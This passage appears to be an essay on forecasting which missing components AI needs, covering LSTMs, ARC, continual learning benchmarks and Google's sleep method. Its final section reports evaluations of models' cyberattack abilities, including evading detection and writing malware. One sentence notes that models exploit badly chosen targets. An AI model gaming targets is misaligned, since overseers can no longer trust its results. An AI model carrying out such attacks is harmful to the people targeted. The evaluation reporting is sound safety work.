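where $f'(s(t))$ is the slope of the unit's function at its current input. The function most people used then has a slope of at most 1/4. If *w* is 1, the signal loses at least three quarters of its strength at every step, and after ten steps less than a millionth is left. This is the vanishing gradient problem. A much larger weight can make the signal explode instead. The signal survives unchanged only if the factor stays at exactly 1, and Hochreiter's fourth chapter, on "constant error flow", builds memory units that can hold information for any length of time. The thesis therefore contained an outline of the remedy as well as the diagnosis. Some of its test runs took up to a week on the workstations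 of the day, and Hochreiter could not run all the comparisons that he had planned.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, tested the problem on a very simple task. A single unit received three values that carried one bit of information and had to hold that bit through 17 steps of noise. Training often failed when the noise was strong, and it very rarely succeeded on long sequences. They also proved that if a network of this kind stores a bit firmly enough to resist noise, the training signal must shrink exponentially with time. They therefore looked for alternatives to ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the error.

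The solution kept gradient descent but changed the network. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a network with units through which the error flows at constant strength and gates that learn when to open and close access to them. The 1994 proof does not cover these units, because it assumes a memory that pulls small disturbances back toward a stable state. In the paper's experiments, LSTM networks learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

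Hochreiter was right, but he also helped make his prediction come true. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who supervised the thesis, recalls in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that the problem motivated all of the group's later deep learning research. A correct diagnosis can lead researchers to develop the missing component sooner, so his prediction was partly a forecast and partly a research plan.

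The 1991 diagnosis also didn't show when the gains would come. *On the Difficulty of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu et al., 2013) still proposed remedies for the same problem, and LSTMs came close to conventional translation systems only in 2014, 23 years after the diagnosis.

### Marcus and symbol manipulation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in *Deep Learning* (2018) and argued that it needed to be combined with symbol manipulation. A symbolic rule such as *f = ma* works for any values of its variables, including ones nobody has tried. Marcus had shown in 1997 that small neural networks could fail to generalize in this way. He trained them to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. They copied some new even numbers correctly but turned 15 into 14, because the last digit had always been 0 in training and they had never learned to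 produce a 1 there. Adding units or layers did not help.

Marcus proposed hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, and repeated the proposal in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) and the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022).

In 2018, Marcus was often right about which abilities were missing. One of his examples was an invented word, "schmister", for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. A person can use the word after hearing one definition, whereas deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction that way. Two years later, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on invented words and found that, given a definition, it could use them sensibly in a sentence. GPT-3 was a larger Transformer trained on more text, with no symbolic component. The main reply to Marcus is therefore that scale supplied much of what he had expected symbols to supply.

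Marcus has answered that the best systems are now hybrids, because they run code and call other conventional software. His 2018 paper supports this, since it counts lines in a computer program as symbol manipulation. Toolformer's arithmetic results also showed that tools help a good deal. But the OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad worked in ordinary language, without a code interpreter. Their success is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstract reasoning required a symbolic component. Symbolic tools made language models more reliable and useful, but the lack of such tools was probably not what had limited the models.

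The same paper contains a better candidate for the missing component, though Marcus doubted it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, had recently pointed to learning from unlabelled data. LeCun's version trained a network to predict the next frame of a video. Marcus thought this useful but expected it to leave "data hungry systems that lack explicit variables". Language models later did much the same with text by predicting the next token. This became pre-training, and it did require a lot of data, as Marcus expected.

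Hinton also told the news site Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, and Axios reported his view that entirely new methods would probably be necessary. However, developers still train large language models with backpropagation.

### Chollet and adapting to new tasks

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system can score highly on a familiar task just by training on enough data. He proposed judging systems by how efficiently they learn new tasks, and published a test called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet suggested that a system might solve the puzzles by searching for a short program that fits the examples.

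For five years, larger models made little difference to scores on ARC. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o about 5%. Then two methods worked within months of each other in 2024. Contestants raised the best score in that year's ARC competition to about 55%, partly by giving models a little extra training on each puzzle's examples before they answered. In December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation.

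This is fairly strong support for Chollet, because both methods adapt to the puzzle at run time and scale alone had failed. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on some of ARC's public puzzles, and neither winning method was the program search he had sketched, although he has described o3 as doing something similar in natural language. The ability was also narrower than the scores suggested, since o3 solved only a few percent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version published in March 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50%. So Chollet identified a missing function, and developers needed several more rounds of improvement to supply it well.

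### Two lists that can be scored item by item

Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in spring 2024 and published the essay series *Situational Awareness* that June. He argued that models were "hobbled", with abilities that they could not use, and that developers would keep removing the obstacles. He counted human feedback, step-by-step prompting, tools and scaffolding among the "unhobbling" gains already made, and named three more to come:

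- *Time to think.* OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. This was a clear success, although Aschenbrenner may have known what his former employer was working on.
- *Context about the job.* A new employee picks up a great deal about a company in the first weeks, and Aschenbrenner thought very long context windows might give models the same knowledge. This has partly happened. Windows of a million tokens are common, but agents still compress long sessions and lose details.
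- *Using a computer.* In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer from screenshots. It completed 14.9% of the tasks on a test called OSWorld, on which people manage about 72%. The best models reached that level in spring 2026, after gradual improvement.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, goes further and gives a month for each component. In January 2027, its fictional leading company starts updating a model's parameters continuously, so training never really ends. Two more components follow in March. One lets a model pass its internal numbers forward as a kind of memory, without turning them into text. The other uses a lot of computation to find good answers, then trains the model to reach them with less.

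None of these is due yet. Researchers still commonly list continual learning as missing, and public reasoning models still write their reasoning as text. The last component already existed in a weaker form when the scenario came out, since DeepSeek had trained small models on R1's long solutions that January. Judging that forecast will require deciding how much better the new version must be to count.

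### An ability that few people had named

GPT-3's best-known new ability was learning a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Earlier models had hinted at this. In 2001, Hochreiter and two colleagues trained an LSTM that could learn new mathematical functions from examples in its input while its weights stayed fixed, and GPT-2 would summarise an article if the prompt ended with "TL;DR". But hardly anybody had argued that predicting the next token in ordinary text, at a larger scale, would produce a general ability to learn from examples.

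OpenAI added no new component to get this ability, so a list of missing components could not have included it. Forecasters who watched only for new designs would have missed it, but those who listed missing abilities, as Marcus did, at least knew what to test for.

### The record so far

The table sorts these nominations by whether people named the component in advance and whether AI turned out to need it. It also includes parallel hardware, which researchers had already called for in the 1980s.

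| Nomination | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel hardware for neural networks, 1980s | Graphics processors, from about 2009 | Named and needed |
| A way to carry error signals across many steps, 1991 and 1994 | LSTM, 1997 | Named and needed |
| Learning from unlabelled data, 2017 | Pre-training, on text instead of video | Named and needed |
| Adapting to a new task at run time, 2019 | Extra training on each puzzle, and reasoning models, 2024 | Named and needed, in another form |
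| Time to think, 2024 | o1-preview, three months later | Named and needed |
| Context about the job, 2024 | Longer windows; no lasting learning | Named; partly supplied |
| Computer use, 2024 | Weak in 2024, near human level by 2026 | Named and needed |
| Symbolic parts in a hybrid, 2018 | Helpful as outside tools | Named but not needed as proposed |
| A replacement for backpropagation, 2017 | Still in use | Named but not needed |
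| Learning from examples in the prompt | GPT-3, 2020 | Hardly named |
| The three components in *AI 2027*, 2025 | Due in 2027 | Too early to score |

Most of the rows are successes, but a success rate based on them would mean very little. People remember Hochreiter's thesis because the LSTM worked, while nobody keeps a list of theses that diagnosed problems no one needed to solve. Six good nominations would be impressive out of ten but could be luck out of several hundred. The table can show that correct diagnosis is possible, sometimes decades ahead, but not how much to trust the next person who makes one. Vague wording also inflates the count, because a phrase like "adapting to new tasks" can fit many inventions that its author did not have in mind.

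AI Impacts' survey of technological jumps has a similar selection problem. Its data include a column for whether each jump was anticipated, but the heading limits this to anticipation by the project's own researchers or by whoever suggested the case. A "yes" therefore means that someone looking back expected to find a jump, which is not evidence that engineers at the time saw one coming. Other columns are for evidence of anticipation and how many years ahead governments knew, but the researchers left these largely empty.

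A fairer test is to score every item on a list written in advance. Aschenbrenner did well, with two successes and one partial success, but three items are very few, and all of them extended work already under way in 2024.

### Dates and sizes are harder

Experts can name a future achievement and still badly misjudge when it will happen. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 6% for the first year. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with a 6% chance do happen, but a government that had planned around the 2030s would have been badly unprepared.

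Hardly any of the nominations in the table included an estimate of how large the gain would be. Marcus wrote only that "major progress might quickly follow" if systems could set their own goals and reason more abstractly. Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that 10,000 times as much thinking at run time might be equivalent to 1,000 times as much pre-training compute, a ratio he took from research on a board game. But the gain from reasoning models has varied enormously between tasks, so no single ratio could have been right for all of them.

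Outside AI, the intercontinental missile was easier to predict. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest earlier crossing by aircraft in AI Impacts' data, in 1945, averaged 288 knots. Anyone who saw that the range of rockets was growing quickly could have predicted that the crossing speed would jump at least 24-fold, and could have estimated when by extending the trend in range. AI forecasters have no equivalent law that links a missing component to the ability it will produce. Their nearest substitute is to build a weak version of the component early and measure how its benefit changes with scale.

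## Which components are thought to be missing now?

Most claims about what AI lacks come from individual researchers arguing for a favourite idea. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to be more systematic. They defined AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, which they took from a well-tested theory of human intelligence and weighted equally in the total score.

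| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The memory questions are ordinary office requests, such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. Neither model scored any points on them. But memory accounts for only ten of GPT-5's 43 missing points, so a perfect memory would raise its total to 67. Anyone who calls memory the bottleneck would therefore have to argue that the other abilities depend on it, which the scores alone can't show.

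*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts the gaps by whether closing them would take routine engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the pre-trained Transformer. It lists vision, hearing, speed, working memory and the tendency to invent facts under routine engineering. In its assessment, only long-term memory needs a standard breakthrough, and nothing needs a paradigm shift. Khoja, who worked on the test, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

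The zero for memory depends partly on which workarounds the test allows. Khoja and Hiscott call using a long context window to imitate lasting memory a "capability contortion", and the test gives no credit for it. Yet GPT-5 took the test in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before answering, which uses skill at writing to make up for weak logic. It is hard to see why only the second workaround should be allowed. A system that kept its memories in files could do a person's whole job and still fail this part of the test.

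### Why models stop learning after release

Developers freeze a model's parameters when training ends. Anything the model learns later stays in its context window and is lost when the session closes. Continual learning is the ability to retain some of it, and several different components might provide that ability.

The main technical obstacle is that new training damages old knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, to research from 1989. A network with two parameters is enough to show it. Suppose the output is

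$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and both parameters are 1. The network has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It now trains on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Only $w_1$ affects this answer, so training raises it to 3 and leaves $w_2$ alone. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 4.

The network could have stored both facts with the values 3 and −1, but training on the new fact alone did nothing to preserve the old one. Training on a mix of old and new examples would have found those values. For a large model, that means going back over an enormous amount of text, which costs too much to do every day. Developers also freeze the parameters because millions of customers share one set, and because safety tests apply only to the version tested.

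*Continual Learning Exam* gives a general formula for the alternatives:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ is the parameters, *s* is anything the system stores outside them, *e* is new experience and *U* is the update method, which can change *s*, θ or both.

### Notes and very long context

The easiest approach is to save text and leave the model's parameters unchanged. An agent can keep its whole history in the context window, edit a file of notes, or search stored memories for relevant ones. Products such as Claude Code and Codex already do some of this.

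*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much continual learning helps in six settings, including software, poker and sales forecasting. In one setting, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables are badly named, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 queries to explore the database before each answer, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

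To separate learning from general skill, they ran each system twice, once with its experience and once starting fresh on every question. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

If experience raises a score from 0.2 to 0.4 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%. That is about what the best system achieved. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, at 25.4%. The results for GPT-5.4 compare different kinds of memory with the same model:

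| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Codex, which compresses long histories | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is a little too strong, since Mem0 equalled it on gain and the margins of error are wide (about nine points either way for full history). A more informative result is that agents often kept early wrong beliefs after feedback showed their answers were wrong. A notepad can make this worse, because an agent may write down a bad guess and keep following it as an instruction.

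The benchmark also favours full context because its sequences are short, at tens of problems each, whereas months of work would not fit in a context window. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in July 2025 that longer windows could not solve this, because going from 2 million tokens to a billion would take too much compute. Full attention would need 250,000 times as many comparisons, and a hybrid design such as Kimi K3's would divide that number by only about four.

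*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer professional tasks. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same job, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. Across 17 systems, the feedback and second try added a median of 5.3 points.

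These numbers are low partly because every failure also forfeits the later assignments. A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it attempted would finish about 24% of the ladders and pass about 46% of all assignments, which is very close to the real results. Learning may still have helped if later assignments are harder, but the test has no fresh-start comparison that would show it.

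Other benchmarks are appearing quickly. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, which arranges coding, research and language tasks in controlled sequences to test whether agents remember and combine earlier lessons. It also applies the idea to AI research. Its agents run a series of machine learning projects, and it measures whether earlier projects change where the agents start, what they try and how well they finish.

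### Training while the model is in use

Test-time training updates a model's parameters using the material it is working on. This helped contestants on Chollet's ARC puzzles in 2024. It counts as continual learning only if the model keeps the updates, and many systems discard them after each problem.

The choice of training material matters a great deal. The SEAL method has a model write its own training material and rewards it for material that improves its later score. On ARC puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 0% when given only examples in its prompt, 10% with ordinary test-time training and 72.5% with SEAL. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had excluded any that standard methods could not solve.

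*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a more ambitious experiment, in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues damaged a model and had it find and repair the fault among its own 27 billion parameters. Larger models repaired themselves better. Downes thinks that people may come to see the work as a turning point. However, the damaged model had a known healthy state to return to, and a model learning a new job has no such known state to aim for.

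### Google's "sleep"

The most developed attempt to move memories into parameters comes from Google, which presented it to a general audience in October 2026 in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, give the details. Their network has a chain of memory blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. The danger comes when a fast block is about to update and overwrite what it holds. The system then goes through these steps:

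1. It works out the update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small group of new parameters to the next, slower block.
3. It trains only these new parameters, so that the network with the update still gives the same answers as the network without it.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary parameters in the fast block for reuse.

The old parameters in the slower block never change, so the new memory cannot overwrite them. In the "dreaming" phase that follows, the model writes practice material about what it has recently read, much as in SEAL, and training rewards material that improves its performance.

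To test this, the researchers trained models on short passages and then asked questions about them with the passages out of sight:

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

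The model learned almost nothing from reading a passage once and training on it. Most of the gain came from practice material, which SEAL already had, so the full sleep method added only two or three points. Even then, the model gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions about text it had just studied.

The stronger evidence for consolidation is a test on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not seen in training. When a model learned both in sequence, ordinary learning from context lost most of its benefit, and ordinary fine-tuning caused the model to forget at least one of the languages. The version with three consolidation stages translated nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. On the ARC puzzles, sleep reached 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL.

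These results are small in scale. The language models in the main comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, and two languages or 200 passages are far less than a person learns in a year at work. The network also needs more active parameters after each sleep, so a long-lived system would eventually have to merge or discard some. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is confident that forgetting is "totally curable" by another method, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He also considers synthetic data "a big mistake", an objection that would apply to dreaming, which benefited greatly from synthetic practice material. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience, so he has a stake in the answer.

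### Is it the main bottleneck?

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) made the best-known case that language models lack the ability to keep learning from experience. He reported spending over a hundred hours building small AI tools for producing his show. He argued that companies had not used language models to transform their work because the models lacked basic abilities, not because managers were slow. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the new version, its next suggestions improved, but it had lost the lesson by the end of the session. A human editor would have remembered the lesson and improved over months.

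Patel also thought the missing ability would have huge effects once models gained it, because copies of one model could work as accountants, programmers and researchers at the same time and pool everything they learned. He considered this equivalent to superintelligence. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck.

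Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic in August 2025. Khoja and Hiscott quote him as saying there were "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". Developers could train models to learn better within a long context, or update their parameters while they process it. The Google results partly support him, since sleep combines known techniques, but they don't show that the combination works in a large model doing a real job.

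Others thought Patel was using the tools badly. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, called the editing example a "Skill Issue" and suggested giving the model well-chosen examples of Patel's style. A company could also fine-tune a model on its own work. Both would probably help with a stable preference such as writing style. The notepad results from *Continual Learning Bench* don't fairly test Mowshowitz's advice, because the models wrote those notes themselves and he wanted a person to choose the examples. But a person then has to notice each lesson and write it down, and much of what an experienced employee knows is never written down.

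*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) notes that AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this effort would be wasted if a humanlike learner were close, because the learner could pick up such skills on the job. The argument is suggestive but not strong, since a company that expects continual learning in two years still has products to sell before then.

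### Patel's change of mind

In August 2026, Patel was still writing about what would follow from continual learning, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026). Three months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

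Nobody had solved continual learning in between, but Patel had changed his view of what AI could do without it. Models had gone from failing school contests to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, and he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics they are good at. A researcher can quickly check whether a new training recipe lowers the loss, and much progress comes from persistently combining known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

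He also relied on signs that the process had begun. Besides METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, he mentioned that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI and Claude figures measure how much the companies use AI, so they are weaker evidence than METR's finding of how much faster the research goes.

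So a lack of continual learning need not delay progress for long, if AI systems without it can do the research needed to develop it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve famous problems but cannot replace his video editor. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

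This argument depends on whether every step of AI research can be checked. Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a model will exploit a badly chosen target. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as loss on unseen text or the time a system takes to master a new video game, and that methods invented for one narrow test have often turned out to be general. The Transformer started in translation, and reasoning training started with school mathematics. Those examples are fair, but they were chosen in hindsight, and a great many other methods did not generalise.

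Another doubt is whether faster engineering produces new ideas. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, fully expects models to be superhuman at running large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". His objection is weak against Patel if continual learning needs only a combination of known techniques, as Amodei suggested, but much stronger if it needs a new idea.

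A third dispute is about experience of the world outside the data centre. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argued that humans could have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree more about the speed of AI progress than about its direction. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

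Continual learning would no longer seem like a bottleneck if models with frozen weights and good notes improved as much over months in a job as a new employee does. Weaker evidence would be if notes or retrieval produced most of the possible gain in a version of Asawa's test with thousands of problems instead of tens.

### Learning from less data

A person can become decent at a new video game in an afternoon. Patel regards this ability as one of the main differences between people and current AI, and Chollet made learning speed the core of his definition of intelligence. Slow learning is a separate problem from forgetting, because a system could keep everything it learns and still need a thousand times as many examples as a person.

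GPT-5 scored zero on the adaptation part of Hendrycks's test, in which the solver works out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The newest evidence is mostly opinion, including Patel's remarks in November 2026. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store. That would be impressive, but it would not settle the question if the AI needed years of simulated play per game. A model would need to reach a typical player's level in a game released after its training, in the same number of hours as that player, for the result to be convincing.

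### Work without checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checked answers requires tasks whose answers can be checked. Toner saw this as a reason for AI's uneven progress, and Wu made a version of the same point in objecting to Patel. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, wrote in 2026 that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, even as it solved old problems. METR's failure to get useful AI tests from models is consistent with this.

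Patel replies that a Millennium Prize problem was solved without this ability. He thinks solving well-defined problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics, where people mainly want understanding. He may be right that the next stage of progress does not need judgement, but judgement would still be missing, even if it were less urgent. Evidence against this candidate would be a blind comparison in which experts preferred a model's research questions to those of experienced colleagues, or a model that was trained only on checked work but improved just as fast at unchecked work.

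### Seeing and understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun has argued that models may need more fundamental advances to learn how the physical world behaves. Khoja and Hiscott think routine engineering will be enough, and their figures support them on some tests but not on others:

| Test | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, spatial reasoning (a subset) | 43.8% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
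| MindCube, remembering a layout | 38.8% | 59.7% | higher |

At the same pace, models would have matched people on SPACE around the middle of 2026, though the last points are often the slowest to gain. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing.

Some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of vision. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got a written description instead of the picture. Enlarging an ARC puzzle without changing its logic also made models do much worse. This resembles an overhang, since better vision would quickly let models use reasoning ability they already have. A human-level score on IntPhys 2 from an ordinary successor to these models would count against LeCun. Robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which Erdil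 expects by the end of 2027, would also count against him, but only if they can also handle a kitchen they have never seen.

### Reasoning without words

A reasoning model passes its intermediate results forward mostly as text, one token at a time, and each token holds far less information than the numbers inside the network. *AI 2027* predicted that models would gain a memory that doesn't use text, which would remove this limit.

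A small experiment in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) points the same way. Before dropping text from its context, a model goes over it several times without generating anything, refining an internal memory. More passes improved the model's later reasoning about the dropped text. The experiment used models of modest size, artificial tasks and a more realistic set of mathematics problems.

There is otherwise little evidence that written reasoning limits models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution shows that reasoning in text can take a lot of compute but can also solve very difficult problems. If text were a bottleneck, a model that can reason without words should clearly beat a model with the same training compute that writes its steps out, and its lead should grow on longer problems. If the two performed equally well at large scale, that would suggest that developers can keep reasoning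 in a form people can read without losing much ability.

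## Do new components make dangerous capabilities jump?

A missing component matters most for safety when its absence holds back a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm. The usual examples are cyberattack, help with biological weapons and automated AI research. Severe harm generally takes a chain of steps, and failing at one can make the others useless. If so, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step, as in Kremer's model of production, and depends largely on the weakest step.

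### A five-step example

Suppose a harmful project has five steps. An AI gets better at four of them every year, but it succeeds at the fifth only 2% of the time because it lacks a component. A specialist who leaves the other four steps to the AI can do the fifth 80% of the time. In year six, the AI gains the missing component, which raises its success rate on the fifth step to 90%.

| Year | AI's success at each of the four steps | AI's success at the weak step | AI completes the project alone | Specialist and AI complete it together |
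|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 60% | 2% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 2% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 4 | 80% | 2% | 0.8% | 33% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% | 1.3% | 52% |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 59% | 59% |

In year six, the AI's chance of completing the project alone rises 45-fold. The specialist's chance rises only seven percentage points, because the specialist was already getting most of the benefit of the AI's help. Someone who tested only the AI alone would have seen almost no danger for five years, while the specialist became ten times as likely to succeed.

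The number of people who could do the harm may still jump in year six, since until then the project needed somebody with a rare skill. Repeated attempts also matter, because in year five an AI that makes 100 independent attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. This helps only if failed attempts use few resources and nobody notices them. A defender who reacts to the first failure removes most of the advantage.

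### Finding the weak step in a cyberattack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method for finding the stages of a cyberattack where AI would help most. The method divides an attack into seven stages, from learning about the target to carrying out the attacker's final aim. The team studied over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack. For each type, they used records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to find the stages that demand the most time, money or skill, then chose tests aimed at those stages.

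The method measures costs because a model can change how many attacks happen without doing anything new. If finding an unknown software flaw takes an expert months, a model that does part of that work makes the whole attack cheaper. Making a stage cheaper has little effect if it already costs little.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, using 50 unpublished challenges. The model solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones but only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection, 30% at writing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws.

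These rates come from small groups of challenges and don't describe the stages of any one attack. As a rough illustration, an attack that needed all four skills at those rates would succeed about 0.08% of the time. Increasing the lowest rate to 40% would raise the attack's success rate to only 0.5%, because information gathering would still be weak. A component that fixed one skill would therefore not have enabled this model to attack effectively on its own. The team concluded that models of the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

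The model most often failed by making small mistakes in its commands, falling back on generic strategies, or repeatedly trying minor variations of something that did not work. It could also issue only 30 commands per challenge, so 11 out of 50 is closer to a minimum than to a measure of its full ability.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The best record of change over time comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. In its tasks, a model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained test systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports cyber time horizons, which work like METR's except that the model must succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7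 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (announced on 7 April 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's collection has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. The horizons of both models were therefore too long for AISI to measure well.

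A rough estimate of the step's size is still possible. AISI gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. If Mythos Preview's horizon was around eight hours, it was 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. At the February rate, those doublings would have taken 23 months, but they took about six, so Mythos Preview came roughly 17 months early. At the slower November rate, it came nearly three years early. The eight-hour figure is a guess based on the longest tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 may already have been below the trend. But even a jump of nearly three years is far short of ten years, and similar to the steps in the historical cases.

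AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model attacks from start to finish. The first range has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A six-step rise in the average therefore came with a rise from zero to 30% in the share of attempts that completed the attack.

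Those results also suggest that some steps were much harder than others. If all 32 were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the range about 22% of the time, and one that averaged 22 would complete it about 46% of the time. Both models completed it less often than that. With ten attempts each, the difference could partly be luck, but a few difficult steps late in the attack would also explain it.

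Steady improvement that carried models past the hardest steps is a more likely explanation for the results than any particular new component. Models from two competing companies passed the trend within a few months of each other, which fits a general improvement better than one company's secret. Mythos Preview also kept improving. A later version completed the first range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. An unpublished training method could also explain the results, because neither company has disclosed everything it changed.

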